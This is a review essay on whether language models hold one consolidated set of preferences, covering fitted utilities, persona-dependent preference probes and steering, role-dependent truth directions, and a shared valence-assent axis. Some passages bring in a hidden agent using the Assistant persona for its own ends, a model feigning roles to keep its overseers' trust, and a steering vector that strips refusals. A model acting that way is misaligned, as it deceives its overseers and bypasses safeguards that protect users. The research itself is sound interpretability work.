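To measure convergence, Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models. More capable models had more similar utilities. The spread between a model's utilities and those of the four models closest to it in MMLU score also fell steadily as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.98. They suggest that the utilities converge because the models train on overlapping data.

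Some of this increase would occur simply because the models' answers became more consistent, even if their underlying values were equally similar at every size. Utilities fitted to a weak model's erratic answers are noisy, and noise in either model's utilities lowers the correlation between them. If half the variance in each model's utilities were noise, the correlation would be at most 0.5 even if their true preferences were identical.

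The similarity chart covers 21 models, none from Anthropic or xAI. Tim Hua and colleagues compared models from both companies in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026) and found that Claude's value rankings correlated negatively with Grok's. They used different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, capable models need not all end up with the same values.

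One experiment in *Utility Engineering* bears more directly on whether a model has a single set of preferences. The researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same network can evidently produce very different preferences when prompted to, so a utility function fitted in one context may not describe the model in another. The model could still have a single objective, because an assistant whose only goal was to follow instructions would also play each politician when told to.

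### Wording, neutral options and context

The original team tested whether its results for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini depended on how it asked the questions. It translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with each other in every test, while randomly generated ones did not. So for these two models, the overall ranking doesn't depend on superficial details of the prompt.

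The answer format can matter more. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To test this, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

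Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are largely products of the method. *Utility Engineering* partly answers this by averaging the model's choices over both orders of the options. A model that was indifferent between two countries could answer A in both orders, and averaging would give the countries equal utilities. GPT-4o instead tended to choose the same countries in either order. It might have a weak preference that it overrides when it can say that lives are equal. In that case, the forced choice measures the weak preference, but not what the model would do if it had a third option.

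Exchange rates also exaggerate small differences in utility. The team fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* is 0.5 for two countries and *b* differs by 1.15, one life in the favored country is worth e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, in the other. If *b* differed by 0.70, the rate would be about four, though the countries' ranking would be the same. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the paper's authors work, has since applied the method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

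Preferences change with the task, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a single objective. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The broad order of the outcomes held, but rankings of outcomes on the same subject often changed, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the prompt and changing the randomness of the answers had much smaller effects.

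In a related test, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes". The researchers tested every pair of contexts for significant differences, making 60 tests per model. They found differences in 15 tests for Llama-3.1-8B and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model. If greater capability made preferences more uniform across contexts, the most capable model should have shown fewer differences. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and real differences between contexts are easier to detect when a model answers more consistently within each one.

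The writing tasks also make the changes harder to interpret, because a model drafting a Reddit post may choose whatever suits the post, just as a speechwriter may argue for a policy without supporting it. The changes could reflect the model's beliefs about what the user wants rather than separate goals. Either way, utilities measured in a single context can't show whether a model has one set of goals.

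### Retesting coherence in 2026

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, proposed a stricter test. The held-out pairs in the original study were new combinations of the same 500 outcomes, so Ajayi and colleagues varied the outcomes themselves. They took statements from that set and built a seven-step ladder around each one, with the feature that makes it desirable growing stronger at every step. They kept the 100 ladders that another model judged to be in a sensible order.

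A study from the lab MINT compared every step on a ladder of successively better statements with 30 fixed alternatives, asking 20 times for each pair. A model passes on an alternative if its likelihood of choosing the ladder's statement never falls as the statement improves. In one failure, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between levels of human happiness and saving an alligator's life. At two points on the ladder, it became less likely to choose human happiness when the level rose. Models passed 59.5 percent of the time on average, according to the lab's slides.

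The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family did not show coherence rising steadily with size:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering improved coherence at every size, and the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues infer that coherence does not simply emerge from capability. Their results weaken the claim that scale alone produces coherence, but the earlier trend may still hold over a wider range. The models in the original study, some with as few as half a billion parameters, were all much less capable than the GPT-5.4 family.

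The pass rates also look lower than they would on the earlier measure, because a model has to get through six steps without a reversal. A model with an independent 92 percent chance of getting through each step would pass about 61 percent of the time (0.92⁶). An average pass rate of 59.5 percent is therefore compatible with fairly orderly preferences that contain frequent small mistakes. But some passes are too easy, since a model that never chooses any step on the ladder also has no reversals.

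Utility fitting seems to have fewer problems with outcomes that differ in quantity than with outcomes that differ in quality. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting for outcomes that save different numbers of people or animals. Within each group, the utilities almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Ajayi and colleagues had excluded outcomes that they could strengthen only in quantity, which may explain part of the difference. Preferring 100 lives to ten requires little more than reading the numbers correctly, so this result replicates the method's consistency but adds little evidence of a unified set of values.

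### From stated preferences to other choices

Asking a model which outcome it prefers measures its stated preference, which may not guide its behavior in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step toward testing this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, and the share rose with MMLU score. This shows that the preferences carry over to a different question format, but the model is still only answering a question about an imaginary choice.

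*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behavior. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes one way to measure such gaps. Researchers ask a model which of two values from a list of 16 is more important to uphold. They then give it 3,000 dilemmas and count each action it picks as a win for the values that support the action. They rank the values from each set of choices and compare the two rankings. The paper argues that the size of the gap depends on how researchers elicit the preferences, so a mismatch may come partly from the questions.

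Hua and colleagues studied responses to realistic requests instead of asking models about their values. They used an existing set of 43,960 questions, each designed to bring two of 3,302 values into conflict, with scores for how strongly the model's response expressed each value. For each language model, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve, and tested it on contests not used in the fitting.

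The ranking predicted 88.1 percent of contests for Grok-4 and 85.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 percent for GPT-4o, 62.6 percent for o3 and 62.4 percent for o4-mini. GPT-4o had scored 92.0 percent in *Utility Engineering*. The two GPT-4o figures aren't directly comparable, because abstract labels such as "legal justice" are harder to score than a choice between A and B, and each value appeared in only about 27 contests on average. Accuracy did not track capability here either, since o3 is a stronger reasoner than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but its responses were much harder to predict from a single ranking.

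Hua and colleagues then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations about 20 pairs of values with four models whose rankings were relatively predictable. The rankings predicted which value a model would express more strongly better than chance, and were more accurate when the two values were far apart. This suggests that single-turn preferences carry over to some other situations.

They carried over less well to refusals. The researchers wrote borderline requests that a model might turn down, then reworded them to appeal to values that the model ranked highly. For example, they tied one request to academic excellence, which Grok-4 favors. Across all the models, this did not reduce refusals. The only apparent effect was for Grok-4 on one set of machine-written requests, and it could be due to chance. Hua and colleagues suspect that training has given these models something like hard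 rules, which override their other values when a request looks harmful. If so, a model could have well-ordered preferences in most conversations but also a separate influence that takes over its decisions in certain contexts. This is how shard theory describes an agent whose goals have not consolidated.

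## One preference direction shared by opposed personas

A persona can change nearly all of a language model's usual preferences at once, while a refusal overrides them only in a narrow set of cases. When asked to play a villain, a model that normally avoids writing threats may choose to write one instead of helping with homework. In a study posted in May 2026 and revised in October, Gilg and colleagues used personas for the most direct test so far of whether a model's conflicting preferences have anything in common inside the network. They found a direction in the activations that partly tracks what the model prefers in whichever role it is playing, even when the roles have opposite preferences.

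### Fitting the probe

The team studied Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger one from Alibaba. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each model was given two tasks at a time and had to choose one and complete it, so it was choosing what to do next rather than comparing imaginary states of the world. The team fitted utilities to these choices using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues.

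They then recorded the model's activations as it read each task alone and fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen.

A probe could do this well just by recognizing topics, since the model likes creative writing and dislikes harmful requests. To check, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a program that represents a text's meaning as numbers but never chooses a task. The model's own activations gave better predictions, and the advantage grew when the researchers left a whole topic out of the fitting. In an earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probe fitted to Gemma's activations reached a correlation of 0.82 on topics left out of the fitting, compared with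 0.35 for a probe fitted to a simpler encoder's output.

The direction also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When the researchers refitted the probe without one of their five task sources, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original. Anyone comparing such directions between checkpoints would have to allow for differences of this size.

### Three tests of the preference vector

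The team set three conditions for calling a direction evaluative. The first is prediction, and the second is that the readings follow changes in preference. To test the second, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence, for example to make the character either love or hate talks about AI. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in reading in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

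The evil persona was a harder case. Its prompt describes Damien Kross, a man who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The difference between the probe's readings for harmful requests and for harmless rewrites of them (harmful minus harmless) was −4.52 for the ordinary Assistant and +1.15 for the evil persona. The text encoder showed no such reversal. But the full reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading at the end of a reply they had written for the model. At the end of the user's request, and at both positions on Qwen, the difference shrank toward zero without changing sign.

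The third condition is steering. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. As they raised the strength from −6 to +6 percent of the activations' typical size, the model went from choosing the first task about 1 percent of the time to choosing it about 99 percent of the time. They chose the 6 percent limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but the effect is very large.

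The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The first experiments used a direction from layer 31, where the probe predicted utilities best, but a later sweep showed that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26.

A further experiment tested whether Gemma has already chosen a task by the end of the user's turn. The researchers showed it the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at that point from one run into the other. If those activations hold the choice, the model should switch to the other task. It did so in 57 percent of cases when they copied every layer. Copying a single layer worked more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34 and almost never at layer 35. In a smaller sample, the swap worked 84 percent of the time with the original tasks and 31 percent of the time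 after the researchers replaced both with unrelated ones. The model therefore seems to store both which task it chose and that task's position. Together, the results suggest that Gemma rates the tasks, stores a choice a few layers later, and then uses that choice to answer, though the researchers call the evidence for the storage step tentative.

### From the Assistant to the villain

The team measured Gemma's preferences in 16 roles and kept a set that differed widely. The set included the Assistant, the villain, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The villain's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only repeated the Assistant's preferences would have predicted the villain's choices slightly worse than chance. When the researchers applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations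 in the villain's role, its predictions correlated at +0.243 with the villain's utilities.

The same held for all 42 ways of training a probe on one persona and testing it on another. Each time, the probe did better than the overlap between the two sets of preferences could explain. This is good evidence that the personas share something, but 0.243 is a long way from the perfect transfer of a fully shared scale. A simple calculation shows how partial the sharing might be. Suppose the probe's reading in the villain's role were a mixture of the two personas' ratings, each with the same spread and with no noise:

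reading = *a* · (villain's rating) + *b* · (Assistant's rating).

Because the two sets of ratings correlate at −0.146, an equal mixture of them would correlate with the villain's utilities at 0.65. For that correlation to be 0.243, the Assistant's weight *b* would have to be about two and a half times the villain's weight *a*. A probe could therefore beat the baseline while still reading mostly the Assistant's preferences, though this ratio isn't an estimate of the true shares, because real readings also contain noise and other information.

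Results for the other personas support the same conclusion. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six characters and applied it to another, its predictions correlated more with the original character's utilities (0.67 on average) than with the new character's (0.43). The probes varied widely in accuracy. The slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, perhaps because a preference for short, easy tasks can be predicted directly from the task text without any rating. With 2,000 tasks in total, average transfer rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four, so there may be a more general direction than the one found from the Assistant's choices.

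The villain result is also fragile. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the Assistant's probe predicted the choices of the same Damien Kross character at −0.16, although a probe trained on a different villain reached 0.68. The two versions used different sets of tasks and read the activations at slightly different places. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas", but in the October revision they claim only that some preference information transfers.

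Steering gives stronger evidence that the personas share a preference direction. With the Assistant's vector, the researchers could change how often the villain chose a given task from 6 to 94 percent, and could make him pick the helpful tasks he is prompted to find disgusting. If the vector only made the model obey its persona prompt, it should have pushed him toward the harmful task every time. The vector could still work by making one task stand out, which would influence any persona's choice, and the researchers do not rule this out.

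Steering during open-ended conversation is harder to explain that way, because there is no second task to choose. Adding the vector made the villain's answers more evil, raising a judge's average score from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's score stayed at the bottom of the scale. The researchers asked questions about the character so the model would have nothing to refuse. In one of their examples, however, the unsteered model refuses to play the villain when asked what makes a meaningful life, and plays it only with the vector added. Part of the increase may therefore come from removing refusals. The same vector also raised the ordinary Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent.

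### The search for a common attractor

A network whose goals had consolidated might still play many characters, but the same preferences should show in all of them. In the extreme version of this idea, an agent outside the Assistant uses that character for its own ends. Writers on AI call this the masked shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah, places it at one end of a range of views. The paper proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text and that later training selects the Assistant from among them. It leaves open whether anything outside the characters has goals.

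Gilg and colleagues tested a mild version, in which every persona has the Assistant's preferences underneath. They took the predictions of one character's probe for another character and removed what the two characters' own utilities could explain. If the Assistant were the common core, the remainder should have resembled its preferences more than any other persona's. Instead, the remainder resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much. It was negatively related only to the villain's preferences. The team concluded that the Assistant is not a special attractor, and no other persona clearly was either.

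This counts against a single set of preferences behind all the characters, but the test could find an attractor only if it resembled one of the seven. It would also have missed a goal that has little to do with which task the model prefers. For example, a model whose main goal was to keep its overseers' trust might play the villain wholeheartedly when they asked it to.

The villain's prompt states outright what he likes, so the model might only be following instructions, as with the simulated politicians. The best evidence against this comes from prompts that give the model conflicting preferences about a task, such as one that has it love cheese and find mathematics tedious, followed by a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the two, but across many such cases, shifts in the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.88 with shifts in the model's choices.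 This shows that the vector reflects how the model resolves the conflict, but the model could still have a further reason for playing the part.

Personas also share other internal features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the Assistant in the small Gemma-3-4B with four roles: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. At the three layers they examined, the roles shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the Assistant, while characters in stories the model wrote shared 1, 7 and 4. Amplifying a few of these features made a character stop and discuss how it would play the role. So some of the Assistant's features remain active when this model plays a role, but they concern its identity and manner, and the study did not measure preferences.

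### Qwen, the sadist and spare directions

The probe predicts preferences better on Qwen than on Gemma but hardly steers them, so Qwen's direction has not yet met the third condition. Steering at the best of six layers gave a swing of 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma at the same strength. Making the vector up to 40 times as strong did not help. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and six layers may have been too few, since Gemma responds only in a narrow range of layers. Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each word through only some of the model's parts, also seems to weaken this kind of steering.

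The team also trained Qwen to be a sadist rather than only prompting it to act like one. After 1,485 examples, it picked the harmful task in 78 percent of pairs but had lost almost none of its general ability. Each persona's probe predicted that persona's own utilities well, scoring 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, but the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 on the Assistant's. The researchers compare this near-zero transfer with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas. The prompted villain, at 0.243, is a fairer comparison and makes the drop look less dramatic. The result is still the clearest sign that training can give a model preferences on a scale of their own.

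Training a persona into the weights does not always have this effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the original model's probe predicted the preferences of all eleven trained characters better than the original model's own preferences did, when the researchers chose the best layer for each character. For a character that hides malice in apparently helpful advice, utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's but 0.25 with the probe's predictions, almost exactly the result for the prompted villain on Gemma.

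Other directions in Gemma's activations also predict preferences. The researchers removed the preference vector from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes, all perpendicular to the first, predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well. They failed on unfamiliar topics, so only the first seems to be a general measure of preference. But the second tracked the preferences of about 20 other personas nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. So if one vector's transfer declined during training, the shared information might just have moved to another direction.

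Gemma also doesn't need the vector to choose. When the researchers deleted it from every word's activations, only 1 to 2 percent of choices changed, compared with 3 to 25 percent when they deleted a random direction. They think the computation is probably spread over many directions, although removing one of 5,376 may be too small a change to tell.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence for pleasure and pain in language models, distinguishes a scale that summarizes an agent's choices, as fitted utilities do, from one that produces them. Williams considers the Gemma steering result the strongest evidence so far of something like a scale that produces choices, but concludes from the deletion experiment that the team has found at most part of the mechanism. That seems right, because the vector is enough to change a choice but the model can still choose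 without it.

### Do larger models keep personas further apart?

Both failures came from the larger model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma may share a scale among its personas partly because this saves space, and that a larger network has room to keep them separate. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, both members of the Gilg team, make the underlying argument that a model of fixed capacity can represent more by reusing the same circuits for every character and reserving a few directions for the differences. Ngo reasoned similarly about values, writing that networks have less need than brains to simplify.

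If this is right, larger networks would be under less pressure to rate everything in common units, and their goals would become harder to trade against each other. That is the opposite of the usual forecast, at least for the shared preference scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) hints at this effect. It recorded three models' activations in several hundred roles and counted how many independent directions accounted for 70 percent of the differences. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Gemma 2 27B needed 4, Qwen 3 32B needed 8 and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19, so the roles were most spread out in the largest model.

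But the models in all these comparisons differ in more than size. They come from different companies, and Qwen-3.5-122B has a different design from the rest. The researchers also produced the sadist differently from the prompted villain. Running the same seven prompts on several sizes of one model family would be a much better test. Even a clear trend toward separate scales would not rule out consolidation, since goals on separate scales can still agree. It would only mean that looking for a shared direction is a poor way to detect consolidation.

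### Directions that change meaning with the role

A model's internal representation of what is factual can also vary with the part it is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from nonfactual answers to yes-or-no questions. They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers, after which the direction classified false answers as factual and true ones as nonfactual. The direction might have been tracking the answer the situation called for, so they fitted a more robust one that also classified answers correctly on opposite day.

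The sturdier direction also reversed, though only for certain questions. The researchers replayed a conversation in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the model's activations placed false answers about chakras on the factual side, and its accuracy on those questions had dropped from 78 percent to zero. General science questions were hardly affected. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each change of speaker. The readings barely changed after a story that the model had clearly written as science fiction. Lampinen and colleagues infer that the model reorganizes its representations to fit its role, while its underlying knowledge stays the same.

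The direction could be described as changing its meaning, or as always having represented what the current speaker would affirm, and seeming to measure fact only because the Assistant usually affirms facts. The second description would make it closely related to the preference vector. Under either description, a researcher who fits a probe in one context can't assume that a high reading means the same thing later in the same conversation.

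The effect of steering can also reverse. Steering the model along a related direction made it answer "yes" more often in an empty conversation, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal. Gilg's preference vector was more reliable, since adding it to a task made the model favor that task under every persona. However, those tests used short prompts rather than long conversations.

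The readings changed somewhat less in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and very little in the 4-billion-parameter version. This is the only size comparison here within one model family, and it fits the idea that larger models adapt more to context. But the smallest model may have been worse at following a long conversation.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much smaller changes when Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The study measured how true the model rated claims now known to be false that the character would have believed, such as that an ether carries light. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, training the model on a character's answers raised the ratings of these claims by only 0.05, and a deeper form of character training raised them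 by 0.12. In models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training, ratings rose by 0.28 for the false claims most affected.

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow. They took their readings from statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from the model's own answers. However, scoring the statements as the model's own words made little difference. The length of the conversation may matter more. If a role usually changes the model's preferences but not its beliefs, the network has several sets of goals that rely on one set of beliefs about the world.

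Comparisons between checkpoints must therefore use the same role and the same stage of the conversation. Otherwise, a model that had only become quicker to adopt a role would seem to have changed its goals.

### Before the model became an assistant

None of these studies followed a model through training, so they provide no lead time. The closest they come is comparing Gemma before and after its developers turned it into an assistant. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on the earlier version's activations predicted the finished assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, although that version had never been trained to choose tasks. The finished model's activations were most clearly better at predicting preferences about harmful requests, mathematics and coding, which developers tend to concentrate on. Similarly, in *The Assistant Axis*, the main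 directions that separate roles were nearly identical in Gemma 2 27B before and after this stage.

The early signal has two possible explanations. The untrained assistant may have represented only features of the tasks, such as whether they were harmful or creative, that later happened to match its preferences. Or it may already have represented what the character it was imitating would want, because that helps predict what the character will write next. If so, the shared scale comes from learning to imitate many people with conflicting goals, and it would appear early in training whether or not the network's own goals ever merged.

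## A single axis for good and true, and the common value scale in human brains

The preference vector rates tasks that a language model might carry out. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) describe a broader direction, the Valence-Assent Axis, which governs both a model's approval of policies and its acceptance of facts. Valence is how good something is, and assent is agreement that something is true. A direction that governs so many judgments is not necessarily the single objective of a consolidated network. Many neuroscientists believe that human brains also rate unlike things on one scale, and people still have many goals.

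### Finding the axis

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. The researchers showed it 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to answer A for support or B for oppose. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9. They recorded the activations just before the answer and applied principal component analysis to the activations for 134 of the statements, which the model supported and opposed about equally often. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on.

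At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3 percent of the variance. The model's position along it correlated with the decision at 0.892, and no other component's correlation reached 0.3. It is not very surprising that the largest component predicted the answer, since the model was about to answer "support" for half the statements and "oppose" for the other half.

The direction also affected a different task, sorting news headlines into positive and negative. The model called more headlines positive when the researchers added the direction to its activations, and fewer when they subtracted it. They then asked the model whether statements about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", were right or wrong, and took the first component of those activations as a truth axis. For the same statements, readings along the truth axis and the original direction had a correlation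 of 0.995. A valence axis, which they found by asking whether single words were positive or negative, gave a correlation of 0.964.

These figures make the directions sound more alike than they are. The vectors themselves have a correlation of only 0.640 for truth and 0.556 for valence. To see how both numbers can be correct, suppose that the activations for the alphabet statements differ mainly in one respect, so that each is roughly

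**x** = **m** + *t* · **v**,

where **m** is the average, **v** is a fixed direction, and *t* is high for statements the model accepts. The reading along any axis **j** is then **j** · **m** + *t* (**j** · **v**). Only *t* changes from one statement to the next, so any two axes that both point partly along **v** will give almost perfectly correlated readings. The similarity of the vectors is therefore the better measure of how much the axes share. At 0.640 they share a good deal, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to perpendicular.

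### The same axis in eight models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven other chat models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each had a similar axis in its middle or later layers, and steering along it shifted both the model's value judgments and how it sorted headlines.

They also tested whether readings along the axis followed the truth or the model's own answers. The table gives the results for the alphabet statements. A score of 1 means the readings separate the two groups of statements perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

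| Model | Similarity of judgment and truth axes | Separates the model's own answers | Separates true from false | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
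| Gemma-2 9B | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |

In seven of the eight models, the axis followed the model's answers more closely than the truth, which is why the researchers use the term "assent". The perfect scores for Gemma and Mistral may mean little, because a model that gets 51 percent right on a balanced set may be giving nearly the same answer every time. The exception was the largest Qwen model, whose readings separated true from false statements almost perfectly, although it answered 22 percent of them wrongly. In that model, the axis seems to represent something closer to a belief than to the model's upcoming answer.

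In a rough check across the five Qwen models, the axes do not appear to merge as models grow. The similarity between the judgment and truth axes fell from 0.804 in the smallest model to 0.606 in the largest, with a low of 0.526 in between, and the similarity with the valence axis showed no clear trend. Five models are few, and the researchers took each reading at a different relative depth, but if larger networks rated more things on one scale, we would expect the similarity to rise.

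### Reasoning that fits the steered verdict

Steering also changed the arguments the models gave. In one task, a model had to compare two words letter by letter and then say whether a claim about their order was right. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B correctly noted that "i" comes after "h", so "ice" does not come before "house". When the researchers steered it strongly toward "right", it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes before "house". Asked whether toads are frogs, the 14-billion-parameter model focused on their differences when steered toward "no", and on how biologists classify them when steered toward "yes".

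Another language model graded the reasoning, and its grades agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 120 responses. In all eight models, steering against the truth on factual questions produced more arguments that were false but consistent with the wrong answer. The effect was no weaker in the larger models. Lu and colleagues call this effect the subordination of reasoning and compare it to motivated reasoning in people.

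With debatable statements, the model could often argue well for whichever side the researchers pushed it to take. At the strongest setting, the grader judged 66.7 percent of the arguments sound when the model was pushed to oppose a statement, and 36.7 percent when it was pushed to support one. The choice of statements may explain part of this gap. Eight of the 30 were claims such as that the Earth is flat or that lucky numbers have power, which are much easier to oppose soundly.

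The experiment does not show that the model forms a verdict first and then reasons to support it, although a direction that can decide the verdict on any subject and shape the reasoning behind it may look like an objective that governs choice in every context. The researchers added the vector at every position in the text, so it also acted while the model wrote each step, and a step such as "i comes before h" is itself a claim that the model can accept or reject. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly that "house" comes before "ice" and then answered "right" anyway. Adding the vector only before the reasoning begins would better test whether an early verdict shapes the argument.

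### A goal, or a way of agreeing?

A goal favors some outcomes over others, but steering along this axis makes the model more favorable, on average, to whatever statement it is considering, whether about a four-day work week or visiting aliens. A model with a hundred unrelated values could express each of them through the same axis of agreement, just as a court uses the same two verdicts, guilty and not guilty, for hundreds of laws with different purposes.

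The axis might encode something as simple as a tendency to say "yes", though several controls count against the crudest versions of this idea. The direction from the A-or-B version correlated at 0.761 with the one from the 0-to-9 version, so it is more than a tendency to print the letter A. The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of words, with the order of the options balanced. Steering had a large effect on pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but no significant effect on pairs such as "banana" and "apple". A general preference for the first option would have affected both.

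These controls leave open whether the axis encodes approval of the content or a preference for affirmative, pleasant-sounding answers. "Support", "positive", "right" and "correct" are all such answers, and a higher number always meant more approval. The researchers could have reversed the scale, or asked whether a statement was false, so that agreeing with the question meant rejecting the statement. They could also have asked about pairs of opposites, such as abortion being legal and abortion being illegal. The axis would encode agreement if steering raised support for both, and something more like a value if steering raised support for one and lowered it for the other.

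The tasks also didn't require the model to choose what to do. Gilg and colleagues had their models pick a task and complete it, whereas the closest equivalent here was choosing a word from a pair. The two teams studied different models, so it is unknown whether the preference vector and the Valence-Assent Axis overlap. Lu and colleagues suspect that the axis emerges when a model first learns from human text, in which truth, value and agreement tend to go together, and that later training refines it. But they examined only finished chat models, so it is unknown how the axis develops during training or how far in advance it could signal that a model's goals are consolidating.

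### Common currency in the brain

Lu and colleagues took their hypothesis partly from the common currency theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain converts the values of different rewards into one neural code so that it can compare them. Much of the evidence concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and the neighboring ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

In the best-known animal experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts while they recorded from single neurons. The choices revealed an exchange rate. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, for example, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three kinds of neuron that the experiment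 found:

- offer value cells, which track the value of one particular juice on offer
- chosen value cells, which track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses
- taste cells, which show only which juice it chooses

In the example, a chosen value cell should respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, as a common currency requires. The responses did not depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared or where the monkey had to look to choose it, so the cells encoded the value of the juices rather than of movements. But different offer value cells tracked different juices, so the brain seems to represent the options separately as well as on a common scale.

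Later studies found that neurons in this region also combined the amount of juice with its probability, its delay and the effort needed to get it. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity reflected the trade-off each monkey made. Brain-imaging studies in people found similar signals for choices between money and food, and for hypothetical moral choices in which people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue.

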